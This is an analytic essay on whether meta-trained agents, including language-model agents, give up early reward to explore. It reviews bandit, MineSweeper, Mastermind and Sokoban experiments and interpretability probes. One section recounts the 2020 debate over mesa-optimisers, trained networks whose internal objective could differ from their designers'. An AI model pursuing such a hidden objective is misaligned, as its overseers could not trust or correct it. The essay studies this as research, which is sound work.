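*Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, an essay, proposes starting every episode with a period free of rewards and penalties. One of its examples is Dactyl, a robot hand that learned to turn a Rubik's cube. Dropping the cube ends the episode with a large penalty, so the hand never learns to shake or stretch at the start, which might help it learn how this particular hand moves. It could learn to do this in a penalty-free period, but the essay reports no experiment.

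Reward masking applies the same idea to whole episodes. In the two-arm bandit, if the first of three episodes doesn't count, the agent's later total after a test is 2 × (0.15 + 0.5q), compared with 1 for the safe arm. Testing is then better when q is above 0.7, instead of 0.9 without masking. An agent that ignores the test result gets q = 0.7, so testing is now better whenever the agent does better by using the result than by ignoring it.

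A free period therefore removes the direct penalty for exploring, but an agent that can't yet use what it finds still has no reason to explore. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) states that counting only the last episode mostly prevents the collapse into greedy behaviour that RL² can suffer. In the DREAM experiments, however, the masked version of RL² was one of the methods that never looked at the map. In the cooking test it explored the fridges only some of the time, and its return was 3.8 times lower than DREAM's.

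Mistakes made during penalty-free practice can also last beyond it. If the hand drops the cube, the cube is still on the floor when the rewards resume. The essay suggests several ways to handle this. The agent could learn to explore only as far as it can without dropping the cube. In a simulator, designers could reset the scene after practice. They could also vary the length of the penalty-free period at random, so that the agent has to work out whether mistakes are penalized before it takes larger risks.

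Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, combine RL²-style training with models that learn, without any reward, to pursue many possible goals. Their exploration bonus fades within each trial as the agent sees more of the task, whereas the bonus in HyperX fades over the course of training. They also vary the weight of the bonus during training and give that weight to the network as an input, so the operator can later shift the agent between exploring and exploiting on a new task. This keeps exploration from disappearing during training, but the operator has to decide how much reward to give up.

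## Do language-model agents learn to do it?

A network that starts from random weights can't yet use what it finds, so early training tends to discourage it from exploring. A language model starts in a better position because it has already learned from a large amount of text and can read a task description, keep a record of its attempts and reason about that record. This raises the questions of whether such models explore without further training and whether training over several attempts makes them give up early success to learn.

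### Prompted models on bandits

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, explore in bandit problems. The main bandit had five arms. The best arm gave a reward on 60% of pulls and the others on 40%. The prompt described the problem, stated the total number of pulls (usually 100) and listed or summarized the results so far, and the model chose the next arm. The study tried 32 prompt designs, some of which hinted at the need to explore, replaced the raw list of results with a summary, or let the model reason before answering.

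In five of ten runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pulled the best arm during the last 50 pulls. Thompson sampling failed this way in 1% of runs, and a greedy rule that tries every arm once and then always pulls the one with the highest average reward failed in 48%. When the prompt asked for a probability for each arm instead of a single choice, GPT-4 kept trying the best arm but spread its pulls almost evenly across the arms, so it gained little from what it had learned.

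Only one combination of model and prompt worked. GPT-4 received a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, a summary of each arm's pulls and average reward computed by a separate program, and an instruction to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 pulls, it abandoned the best arm in 3%. When it received the raw list of pulls and rewards instead of the summary, it abandoned the best arm in 12%.

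Total reward would have hidden the failures. On a scale where 0 means always pulling a worse arm and 1 means always pulling the best, the plainest prompt had a median score of 0.63 over 100 pulls, against 0.47 for Thompson sampling. Some runs settled on the best arm early by luck and did very well. Over 500 pulls, the same prompt scored well below Thompson sampling.

Even the successful combination isn't evidence that the model gives up immediate reward to learn for later. Its choices looked most like Thompson sampling, which keeps exploring even on the last pull. The prompt stated the total number of pulls, so an experimenter could test whether the model plans for later pulls by showing it the same history with two pulls left and with seventy left, and comparing its choices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they gave GPT-3.5 fixed histories of 30 pulls and asked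 for the next arm, but they varied the algorithm that had produced the histories, not the number of pulls left.

Later accounts of prompted models differ in emphasis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that choose better actions from round to round when they receive a numerical reward after each response. *Connect the Dots* (2026) states that frontier models still fall short when they must adapt to an unfamiliar environment and balance exploration with exploitation. Both can be true, because a model can improve from the results it happens to get without choosing actions in order to learn from them.

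### Training on three attempts

Jiang and colleagues used a method they call LaMer to train Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on the cross-episode return with a discount of 0.6. In MineSweeper, the agent opens cells on a 6 × 6 board with three hidden mines, and opening a mine ends the attempt. In Webshop, a simulated online shop, it has to buy a product that matches a description. In Sokoban, it pushes two boxes onto target squares. A trial allows up to three attempts at the same problem and stops at the first success.

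The comparison methods train on each attempt separately. The strongest is GiGPO, which evaluates each action relative to others taken from the same state. LaMer also uses GiGPO for its outer loop, so the two differ mainly in whether attempts are connected. Both used the same number of attempts per update. The scores are pass@k, the percentage of problems the agent solves at least once within k attempts.

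| Task | Training | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | GiGPO, single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO, single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | GiGPO, single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

On MineSweeper, the LaMer agent's success rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the GiGPO agent's on the first attempt, but 19.3 points higher within three attempts. On the second attempt, the LaMer agent solved 40% of the boards it had failed on the first, while the GiGPO agent solved 6% of the boards it had failed.

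The lower first score is worthwhile under LaMer's own objective, which counts a success as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. The LaMer agent averages 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 = 0.60 per MineSweeper board, compared with 0.54 for the GiGPO agent. On Webshop the totals are 0.79 and 0.74. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned to explore actively in early episodes and adapt from its mistakes.

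Prompting alone did very little. When the researchers asked the untrained model to reflect in writing after each failure, it solved 9.8% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts.

### Other explanations for the lower first score

Pass@k rises for any agent whose attempts vary, even one with no memory. An agent with an independent 44.1% chance of solving each board on every attempt would solve 69% of boards within two attempts and 83% within three, which is more than LaMer achieved. Real boards differ in difficulty, so an agent without memory would do worse than this, but the rise from 44.1% to 74.4% doesn't by itself show that the agent learned anything between attempts.

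The GiGPO agent hardly improves because it tends to play the same way each time. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's sequences of moves were more varied than those of agents trained on single attempts, and they treat this as a sign of exploration. But opening cells at random would also produce variety, and the untrained model, which had the most varied moves of all, solved very few boards.

The evidence that the LaMer agent uses its memory is better. When the researchers trained agents that kept only their written reflections, pass@3 on MineSweeper was 80.5%, compared with 69.5% for agents that kept only the record of their moves. On Sokoban the scores were 56.4% and 34.8%. Changing what the memory contains wouldn't make such a difference to an agent that ignored it. The researchers also gave the GiGPO agent the same kind of memory at test time, and its MineSweeper score rose from 55.1%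 to 60.4%. This closes about a quarter of the gap to LaMer, so most of the gap comes from the training.

An agent can use what its first attempt happened to reveal without having given up reward to reveal it. LaMer's lower score on first attempts could instead come from less practice at them, because it groups its attempts into trials and so gets only eight first attempts at each task in an update, while GiGPO gets 24.

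First-attempt scores also depend heavily on the details of training. The four methods that trained on single attempts ranged from 29.7% to 52.0% on the first MineSweeper attempt. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer beat GiGPO on the first attempt, 47.7% to 39.1%, and on the last, 65.6% to 42.2%. The LaMer agent improved on later attempts with no visible sacrifice in the first. It could still have given up some first-attempt success compared with the best it could have done on a single attempt, but GiGPO's score doesn't show what that best would be.

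Sokoban is a useful check because the agent sees the whole board, so a perfect reasoner would solve every solvable board on the first try. LaMer's lead still grew from 0.8 points on the first attempt to 11.8 within three. Later attempts can help because the model sees where its plan failed and tries another. This requires memory and some variety, but the model doesn't have to give up immediate reward to gain information. Some of the improvement on the other tasks may come from the same process.

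LaMer's trials end at the first success, so failing early loses less reward than it would if the trials continued. With a discount of 0.6 per attempt, an agent that fails the first attempt and solves the second collects 0.6 instead of 1, a loss of 0.4. If every trial ran for three attempts and the agent could repeat any success, it would collect 0.96 instead of 1.96, a loss of 1. But because LaMer's trials end at the first success, the agent never gets to reuse what it learned from a success, and the information it gathers matters only if it fails.

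None of these experiments tests whether exploration fades when no attempts remain. The prompts that Jiang and colleagues publish don't mention how many attempts are left, so the agent can only infer the number from the earlier attempts in its context.

MineSweeper would allow a precise test. There are only 7,140 ways to place three mines on 36 cells, so for any partly opened board, a program could list the placements that fit the visible numbers and calculate the chance that each closed cell hides a mine. An agent that gives up immediate reward to learn would sometimes open a riskier cell than necessary when it had attempts left, because the result would help it later. On the same board, with the same record of past attempts, it would not do so if it knew the current attempt was the last.

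### The discount and unfamiliar tasks

If LaMer's agents were giving up early reward to learn for later episodes, a higher discount factor should lower their first scores and raise their later ones. Jiang and colleagues trained agents with several discount factors, but their discussion focuses on pass@3, the success rate within three attempts. A discount factor of 0.6 gave the best result on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 was best on MineSweeper.

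When a trial stops at the first success, the undiscounted return is 1 if the agent ever succeeds and 0 otherwise, so maximising it is the same as maximising pass@3. If training worked perfectly, discount factors closer to 1 should therefore give higher pass@3 scores. They didn't on two of the three tasks, which suggests that the discount factor also affects how easily the agent learns. A discount factor near 1 credits early actions for later successes that may have had little to do with them, which could make the updates noisier.

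The researchers also trained agents on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld and tested them on two other kinds. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that required cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks that required placing two objects, the scores were 50.2% and 36.0%. LaMer also led by 90.2% to 67.9% on cleaning an object, one of the chores used in training. Its advantage therefore carried over to new chores but wasn't consistently larger there. These scores are better evidence of robustness than of investment, because each is a single success rate that doesn't separate first attempts from later ones.

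LaMer's advantage shrank in one case when the games were made harder. It led by 5 points on the MineSweeper boards with the most mines and by 10 on the Sokoban boards with the most boxes.

### Rewarding improvement

*MAGE*, which rewards each episode for its improvement over the one before, also trains Qwen3-4B, with three episodes per trial. The paper describes the method as optimising the last episode's return, but the training discount of 0.6 changes that objective considerably.

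For an action in the first episode, with returns R₁, R₂ and R₃, the discounted sum of improvements is

R₁ + γ(R₂ − R₁) + γ²(R₃ − R₂) = (1 − γ)R₁ + (γ − γ²)R₂ + γ²R₃

At γ = 0.6, the weights on the three episodes are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36. The first episode carries the most weight.

| Objective | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer, discount 0.6 | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| MAGE, discount 0.6 | 40% | 24% | 36% |
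| MAGE, discount 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| MAGE, no discount | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The method does move weight from the early episodes to the last one, so it makes early failure cheaper than LaMer does. But the claim that the agent has no incentive to do well in the first two episodes holds only without the discount. (The formula printed in *MAGE* counts the last improvement twice, which would give weights of 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72. Since the paper models its formula on LaMer's, this is probably a slip in notation.)

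On Sokoban, the MAGE agent's success rate rose from 40.6% on the first attempt to 77.3% by the end of testing. The MAGE paper attributes this "slow-start, high-finish" pattern to strategic probing, but the two earlier objections apply here too. The board is fully visible, so there is nothing for probing to uncover. The scores also count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, and three independent attempts with a 40.6% chance each would already reach 79%.

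In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the three-episode trials but stopped crediting actions for reward earned in later episodes. The agents still improved from one attempt to the next, although their final performance was lower. Part of the improvement therefore doesn't require an incentive to give up immediate reward, and the rest could come from either better exploration or better use of the record.

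*MAGE* also reports results for LaMer that conflict with the original ones. LaMer finished below GiGPO on three of five tasks:

| Final success rate | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| Webshop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |

Jiang and colleagues found LaMer about 14 points ahead of GiGPO on Webshop, but in the MAGE experiments it was 9 points behind. Those experiments let the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues switched that mode off. Researchers also tend to tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. Still, the advantage of training across attempts appears to depend on details that neither group has identified.

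The two games against an opponent are closer to the bandits of earlier sections, because the opponent's strategy is hidden and fixed throughout a trial. An agent could give up a game of tic-tac-toe to find out how the opponent responds to an unusual opening. MAGE's lead over GiGPO was largest on tic-tac-toe, at about 26 points, but we can't tell from a final success rate whether the agent played its early games this way. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, MAGE matched GiGPO, and both reached what the researchers give as the highest possible score.

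### Search agents without feedback

Xiao and colleagues applied the idea to answering questions with a search engine. Their agent, MR-Search, searches Wikipedia, gives an answer, reflects on what it did and tries again. During training, each correct answer earns a reward. After training, the agent is not told whether its answers are right, so it can learn only from the pages it has read and its own reflections.

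With a seven-billion-parameter model, the agent answered an average of 46.0% of questions correctly across seven question sets. The average was 43.8% when the cross-episode discount was 0, so that an attempt earned no credit for later answers, and 43.5% for an agent trained to answer only once. Credit for later answers therefore added about two points, and without it the extra attempts hardly helped.

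When Xiao and colleagues stopped counting the reward of the first two attempts, scores fell on seven of the eight question sets. They rose only on ASearcher, where questions need longer searches, from 41.3% to 43.2%. On easier questions, an agent has little to gain by giving up reward, because searching thoroughly is the best way to get the first answer right and also prepares the agent for the second. Giving up reward would make sense only if the agent had to spend a limited number of searches on a line of inquiry unlikely to help until later. ASearcher may contain more cases like this, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

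### Trials that continue after a success

The strongest evidence on larger models comes from *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, published in February 2026. Its method, ORBIT, trains language models on five games, including Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and tests them on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Every trial lasts three episodes, whether or not the agent succeeds, and the agent's reward is the number of episodes it solves. The researchers report the success rate of each episode separately, so varied attempts don't raise the score as they do with pass@k.

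With an eight-billion-weight model, success in the third episode was:

| | Untrained | Trained on single episodes | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each episode on both games, while the success rate of the agent trained on single episodes levelled off or fell. ORBIT had never trained on these games, so this is good evidence that it learns within a trial. A 14-billion-weight version of ORBIT matched GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model from OpenAI, when results were averaged over the two games.

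The researchers then compared models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Larger models improved most in the third episode and only slightly in the first, and the 14-billion-weight model's first-episode score could even drop. The researchers suggest that larger models may spend more of the first episode gathering information. One would expect this pattern if models gave up early reward to learn for later episodes, but they compared each model at the stage of training where its third-episode score was highest. Because scores are noisy, this choice favours lucky third-episode results but not lucky first-episode ones, so it could produce some of the pattern.

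In the second episode, the untrained model reached an average of 1.64 new states after a failure, compared with 4.11 for the agent trained on single episodes and 4.69 for ORBIT. Most of the increase came from single-episode training. More importantly, an agent that has failed to find the goal in a maze gives up no immediate reward by trying a new corridor, because that is also its best chance of succeeding in the current episode.

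Mastermind would be a better place to look for a sacrifice. The agent gets three guesses per episode, and the hidden code stays the same across episodes. A guess that the earlier clues rule out can still narrow down the possible codes. Making such a guess at the end of the first episode gives up any chance of winning that episode but can help in the next ones, whereas at the end of the third and final episode it is useless. An experimenter could give the agent the same clues in both positions and check whether it makes these guesses only in the first. The guesses would also have to be informative, since a model might contradict the clues by mistake.

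More recent work has moved towards agents that learn over longer periods. *Connect the Dots* (June 2026) trains language models with a method close to RL² and notes that researchers disagree about whether an agent's weights, its context or both should change as it learns. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), one model, the reflector, reads a batch of another model's attempts and writes the instructions for the next batch. To give up immediate reward for learning, the reflector would have to write instructions that make the other model do worse for a while but reveal something useful. *LatentGym* (2026) is a testbed in which experimenters can control the hidden structure of the tasks, so they could vary how much an agent stands to learn from an early sacrifice.

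## Is the agent planning to learn, or only acting as if it were?

Suppose that in the Mastermind test, the agent makes guesses that cannot win, purely to narrow down the code, but only when more episodes follow. It would then meet all four conditions of the working definition. We still wouldn't know how it chooses those guesses, because quite different computations in a network can produce the same choice.

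### Three mechanisms behind one choice

The two-arm bandit, with a safe arm that gives 0.5 and an uncertain arm that gives 1 on good tasks and 0 on bad ones, is simple enough to show the difference between planning to learn and only acting that way. In this version, the share of good tasks varies from trial to trial, and the agent receives the current odds of a good task and the number of episodes left.

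The agent may be following a stored rule, such as "pull the uncertain arm once, stay with it if it gave 1, and otherwise pull the safe arm". An agent following this rule only has to remember one result, and it ignores the odds.

Another is a belief tracker. Its memory holds the probability that the task is good, which changes with each result, and a simple decision rule turns that probability into an action. For this bandit the exact decision rule is short. With n episodes left and a probability p that the task is good, testing the uncertain arm brings p × n + (1 − p) × 0.5 × (n − 1) on average, and always pulling the safe arm brings 0.5 × n. Testing is better when

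p > 1 / (n + 1)

The threshold is 50% with one episode left, 33% with two, 25% with three and about 9% with ten. The agent only has to compare its belief with this number.

The third possibility is search, in which the agent works out the consequences of each arm when it has to choose. With three episodes left and odds of 30%, it would follow both possible results of a test through the later episodes, arrive at the totals calculated earlier (1.6 for testing and 1.5 for the safe arm), and test.

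At these odds and this trial length, all three agents pull the uncertain arm first and make identical choices afterwards. With two episodes left, the agent with the stored rule tests the uncertain arm when it shouldn't, while the other two pull the safe arm. But a stored rule can also depend on the number of episodes left, so the distinction between a stored rule and a belief tracker isn't sharp. A belief tracker uses a summary of all the evidence, while a stored rule uses a few surface features, such as whether the agent has tried an arm.

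### How foresight ends up in the weights

The threshold 1/(n + 1) comes from comparing possible futures, but an agent that uses it only has to compare the odds with the threshold. The outer loop can train such a threshold into the weights without anyone deriving it. During training, the network plays many trials with different odds and lengths. At odds of 30% with three episodes left, trials that begin with a test return more on average than the others, so the updates make testing more likely. With two episodes left, they return less, so the updates make testing less likely. After enough trials, the network tests at these odds with three episodes left but not with two.

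The later episodes that justify the test took place in earlier training trials. When the trained agent chooses, it responds only to "30%" and "three episodes left".

Foresight can also be a learned prediction. Rentschler and Roberts's agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, which includes reward from later episodes. With three episodes left at odds of 30%, a network trained this way without a discount would output about 1.6 for the uncertain arm. That value includes reward from the two later episodes, but the network predicts it without working out what would happen in either.

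Duff described his approximation method as "compiling" an optimal learning strategy that can then be "loaded" into an agent. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about networks with memory. They say that meta-learning turns the hard problem of probabilistic inference into "a curve fitting problem", and that the network learns a rule for updating its memory as well as a rule for acting. They conclude that a slow learning process with enough data and computation can learn "an entire reasoning procedure". For the two-arm bandit, that procedure might only update a probability and compare it with a threshold.

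An agent with a stored threshold behaves exactly like a far-sighted one as long as the threshold is right. If the safe arm's payout changed, the right threshold would change too, and this agent could not work out the new one.

### The dispute over Botvinick's claim

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued about how much to conclude from agents of this kind. Matthew Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind and a co-author of the eleven-armed bandit experiment, had said in an interview that his group trained a network with one learning algorithm and saw another emerge "out of thin air". He named three conditions for this: the network has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the training tasks resemble one another.

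Adam Scholl summarised the interview and a related 2018 paper in an online post. The paper proposed that, similarly, the brain's dopamine system trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then carries out a second, faster kind of learning. One supporting experiment used two-armed bandits whose payout odds were sometimes stable and sometimes changed often. People adjust their estimates faster when the odds change often. A trained network did the same with its weights frozen, so the adjustment must have happened in its activity.

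The result alarmed Scholl, who read it as a relatively clear example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective. The worry is that such a network's objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on. Scholl also took the result as tentative evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimisers.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that this was basic reinforcement-learning theory. An agent that doesn't know which arm is best has to base its choices on past rewards, so the best policy depends on the history. Because reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, a trained bandit player that explores first and then exploits what it has found should be no more surprising than a Pong network that responds to the position of the ball. Shah accepted that one could call this learning a learning algorithm,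 but he considered the behaviour almost no evidence that the weights encode a search, since the network might have memorised what good behaviour looks like.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the essay that introduced the term mesa-optimiser, agreed that the result revealed nothing about the network's internal structure. He also gave a reason to expect the network to adapt through its activity. The outer loop can change the weights only after the agent has acted and received its reward, so if a good choice depends on what happened earlier in the same trial, the network has to adjust by itself.

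Scholl pointed to an experiment designed to tell whether such a network relies on stored action values or looks ahead using a model of its environment. The results favoured looking ahead. But after thousands of trials with the same structure, a network could also have learned to give the same answers without looking ahead, as in the threshold example.

Another sceptic had suggested that the network might simply pick whichever image gave the most reward over the last ten steps, with an occasional random choice. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied that this heuristic does worse than the best policy, and that tracking the winning arm would take a single neuron. The researchers claimed that these networks carry out amortised Bayesian inference, meaning that most of the computation happens once, in training, and the network then needs little computation to update a summary of the evidence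 after each result.

The sceptic's suggestion is nearly sufficient for the experiment with two images, because the agent only has to repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. Gwern's argument is stronger for bandits with random rewards, because a good policy there has to consider both how often each arm has given a reward and how often the agent has tried it.

Gwern and Shah can both be right, because a network that tracks beliefs does more than follow a crude stored rule but still doesn't need to search. Shah's argument is weaker on whether training produces such a network. He noted that his claim that reinforcement learning finds good policies has many caveats, and Norman and Clune's spinning agents show how much those caveats matter.

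### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Abram Demski, who also took part in the discussion, proposed separating two meanings of optimisation. His earlier essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, in which a process examines many candidates and picks the best, from control, in which a process steers the world as it goes. A thermostat is a controller that moves the room towards a target temperature without comparing possible futures.

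The essay points out that the definition of a mesa-optimiser covers only selection, because it requires the system to search internally. Demski didn't want to reserve the word "optimisation" for either selection or control. He also noted that a controller need not represent its goal anywhere, so an observer may have to infer it from the controller's behaviour.

Demski then applied the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher searches through options internally, and a mesa-controller steers towards a result without such a search. In the two-arm bandit, an agent that searches is a mesa-searcher, while one that uses a stored rule or a belief tracker is a mesa-controller. A mesa-controller can test an arm at the right time without anything in its memory that represents wanting to know how much reward the arm gives.

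Demski argued that a network running a learned learning algorithm could adapt to new situations and do things nobody foresaw, even if it never searches. This weakens the case for worrying less about control than about search, which is that a controller such as a thermostat cannot come up with a strategy.

He also asked when a network counts as a learner, using the weather as an example. Suppose that the longer it has rained, the more likely rain is the next day. A forecasting network that has learned this pattern will predict rain better and better as a wet spell goes on, even with its weights frozen. The network has only learned one good model of the weather, though someone could describe its improvement as rapid learning about rain. If the patterns keep changing, a model that covers them all starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski thought the distinction was real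 but had a very fuzzy boundary, while Shah leaned towards a continuous spectrum.

Demski at first took the emergence of learning as significant evidence that mesa-optimisation was common, but later said it was only a small amount of evidence. Still, thinking it through had made him expect more problems with trained objectives.

### Beliefs inside trained networks

Looking inside the networks can partly answer this question. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents on 14 small tasks. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next flip of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandits. Each trial lasted 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents, and in the bandits they lost nearly the same amount of reward while learning.

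Similar behaviour doesn't imply similar computation, so the researchers also compared memories. A Bayes-optimal agent playing a bandit that pays either 1 or 0 needs four numbers, the successes and failures for each arm. The bandit network's memory holds 512 numbers. The comparison, adapted from a method in theoretical computer science, works as follows:

1. Feed both agents the same sequence of pulls and rewards, and reduce the network's memory to as many numbers as the Bayes-optimal agent needs.
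2. Train a small separate network to translate the memory states of one agent into those of the other.
3. Measure how far the translated states are from the real ones.
4. Let the agent act from the translated states and measure how much its results change.
5. Repeat the procedure in the opposite direction.

If translation works well both ways, the two agents are doing equivalent computations. If it works in only one direction, one agent keeps distinctions that the other drops.

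Translating the trained network's memory into beliefs worked well, and acting on those beliefs gave nearly the same results. The reverse translation worked less reliably. Mikulik and colleagues think the network stores more information than it needs. For example, it may store two sequences of coin flips differently even if they have the same number of heads and tails, and nothing in its training rewards a compact memory.

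One check found that, in the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memories that translated well into beliefs. A large random network tends to send every history to a different memory state, so its memory records everything that happened, and a capable translator can compute the belief from that record. Finding the information for a belief in an agent's memory therefore doesn't show that the agent uses the belief. The better evidence is that acting from the translated states reproduces the trained network's results.

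These results are evidence against a crude stored rule and for something like belief tracking, but not for search. The Bayes-optimal agent in the bandit tasks doesn't look ahead when it acts, because it uses Gittins indices computed beforehand. A network that matches it could be doing the same, using indices that training stored in its weights.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a wider set of tasks in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They trained a standard RL² agent and an agent with an added part that learned to predict the next observation and reward. The second agent's policy received only the summary that this part produced, and reward-based updates changed the policy but not the summary.

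Their version of the Tiger problem shows belief tracking clearly. One of two doors hides a tiger, and the other hides a treasure. Opening the treasure door earns 10, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 and gives a noisy clue about where the tiger is. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than about 91% sure the treasure is behind it, so a good agent keeps listening until its belief passes a threshold. If each clue were right 80% of the time, the agent would need at least two more clues pointing to one door than to the other. Both kinds of agent came close to the best possible reward in the easier versions. In the hardest version, where the tiger moves and clues are unreliable, only the agent trained to predict came close.

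The most informative result comes from a bandit like the eleven-armed one of Wang and colleagues, in which an "oracle" arm gives little reward but reveals the target arm. The agent trained to predict learned the optimal policy. The RL² agent learned to pull the oracle arm first but did not consistently use that information.

An agent that planned by search would pull the oracle arm in order to use the answer. Pulling it and then neglecting the answer looks more like a fixed first move learned in training. Training can sustain such a move because, in the five-pull version, the oracle arm is worth pulling even for an agent that often misuses the answer. This result is only suggestive, since an agent that searched but had an unreliable memory could behave the same way.

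Even where both agents played the ordinary bandits almost perfectly, the RL² agent's memory was further from a compact belief than the other agent's. When Kuo and colleagues also trained the summary with the reward-based updates, it came no closer to the Bayes-optimal belief overall. The compact belief seems to come from learning to predict rather than from learning to earn reward.

### Learning algorithms in a transformer

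*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes a theorem showing how a transformer, which has only its context for a memory, could run a standard learning algorithm. With suitably chosen weights, each layer carries out one round of temporal-difference learning, which estimates how much reward follows each state:

w(l+1) = w(l) + Σᵢ (Rᵢ₊₁ + γ w(l)·φᵢ₊₁ − w(l)·φᵢ) φᵢ

Here φᵢ is a list of numbers describing the i-th state in the context, Rᵢ₊₁ is the reward that followed it, and γ is the discount per step. The list w(l) holds the value estimate after l layers, so w(l)·φᵢ is the predicted value of state i. The expression in the outer brackets is the error in that prediction.

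Suppose the context records one walk from A to B to an exit with a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9 and all estimates start at zero. After the first layer, the estimate for B is 1 and the estimate for A is still 0. After the second layer, the estimate for A is 0.9. Information about the reward moves back one step per layer, and the network's weights never change.

The theorem shows that a network can learn within a single forward pass if its weights are chosen for that purpose. It doesn't show that an agent like this plans to learn, since temporal-difference learning estimates the reward that follows each state and assigns no value to gaining information.

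Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a trained transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent experiments. The network did part of the computation while storing each experience, kept the intermediate results in memory, and looked them up when it had to act. This strategy is neither learning action values directly nor planning with a model of the environment, the two standard descriptions. It falls somewhere between a belief tracker and a searcher, because the network does some of a searcher's work earlier in the trial, before the moment of choice. The three mechanisms are useful reference points, but a trained network may combine them.

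### Planning inside Sokoban agents

The best evidence that training can produce real search comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained without a built-in model of how the puzzle works. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

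To look for plans, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's activity. For each square of an 8 × 8 board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than equally simple probes that were given only the board. This comparison checks that the probes aren't working out the answers by themselves.

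The predicted moves tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the network started on an appealing route, abandoned it as infeasible and built a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a search that extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. They then steered the agent's behaviour by altering the plans inside the network. Networks of this type also play better with extra computing time, as expected if they use it to improve a plan.

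Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a similar network stores its plan for future pushes in particular parts of its activity, and that its connections encode how each push changes a box's position. The network learned part of a model of the game, although it was not explicitly trained to learn one.

In an earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network has a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and influences them. They also found a behaviour that looks very much like investment. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in circles, which gives the network more time to compute before it commits to a push. They show that training encourages this pacing. The agent uses extra moves early to do better later, but it learns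 nothing about the puzzle, whose whole board is already visible, so pacing fails the second condition of the working definition.

A plan to learn would have to be more complicated than a Sokoban plan because it has to cover several possible results. In Sokoban the agent knows what each push will do, so its plan can be a single path. In the three-goal maze of Norman and Clune, an agent planning to learn would plan to try a new goal, then return to it in the next episode if it is good and go elsewhere if it is bad.

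Researchers could adapt the method of Bush and colleagues to look for such a plan. They would train one probe to predict, before the agent touches the goal, where it will go next if the goal gives a reward of +1, and another to predict where it will go if the reward is −1. If both probes worked, and changing either plan inside the network changed whether the agent touched the goal, that would be good evidence that the agent looks ahead to its own learning.

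### Tests that would tell the mechanisms apart

Outside observers can also vary the task. The table lists what each mechanism predicts for the two-arm bandit, assuming the agent is told the odds, the number of episodes left and the payout of the safe arm.

| Change to the task | Stored rule "try it once" | Belief tracker | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer episodes left, within the range of training | Still tests | Stops testing | Stops testing |
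| Many more episodes than in training | Still tests | May use the wrong threshold | Adjusts |
| A new payout for the safe arm | Still tests | May use the old threshold | Adjusts |
| More computing time per choice | No change | No change | Better choices on hard problems |

Changing the number of remaining episodes within the range used in training shows whether the agent takes that number into account. It can't distinguish an agent that tracks beliefs from one that searches, because both stop testing at the right point.

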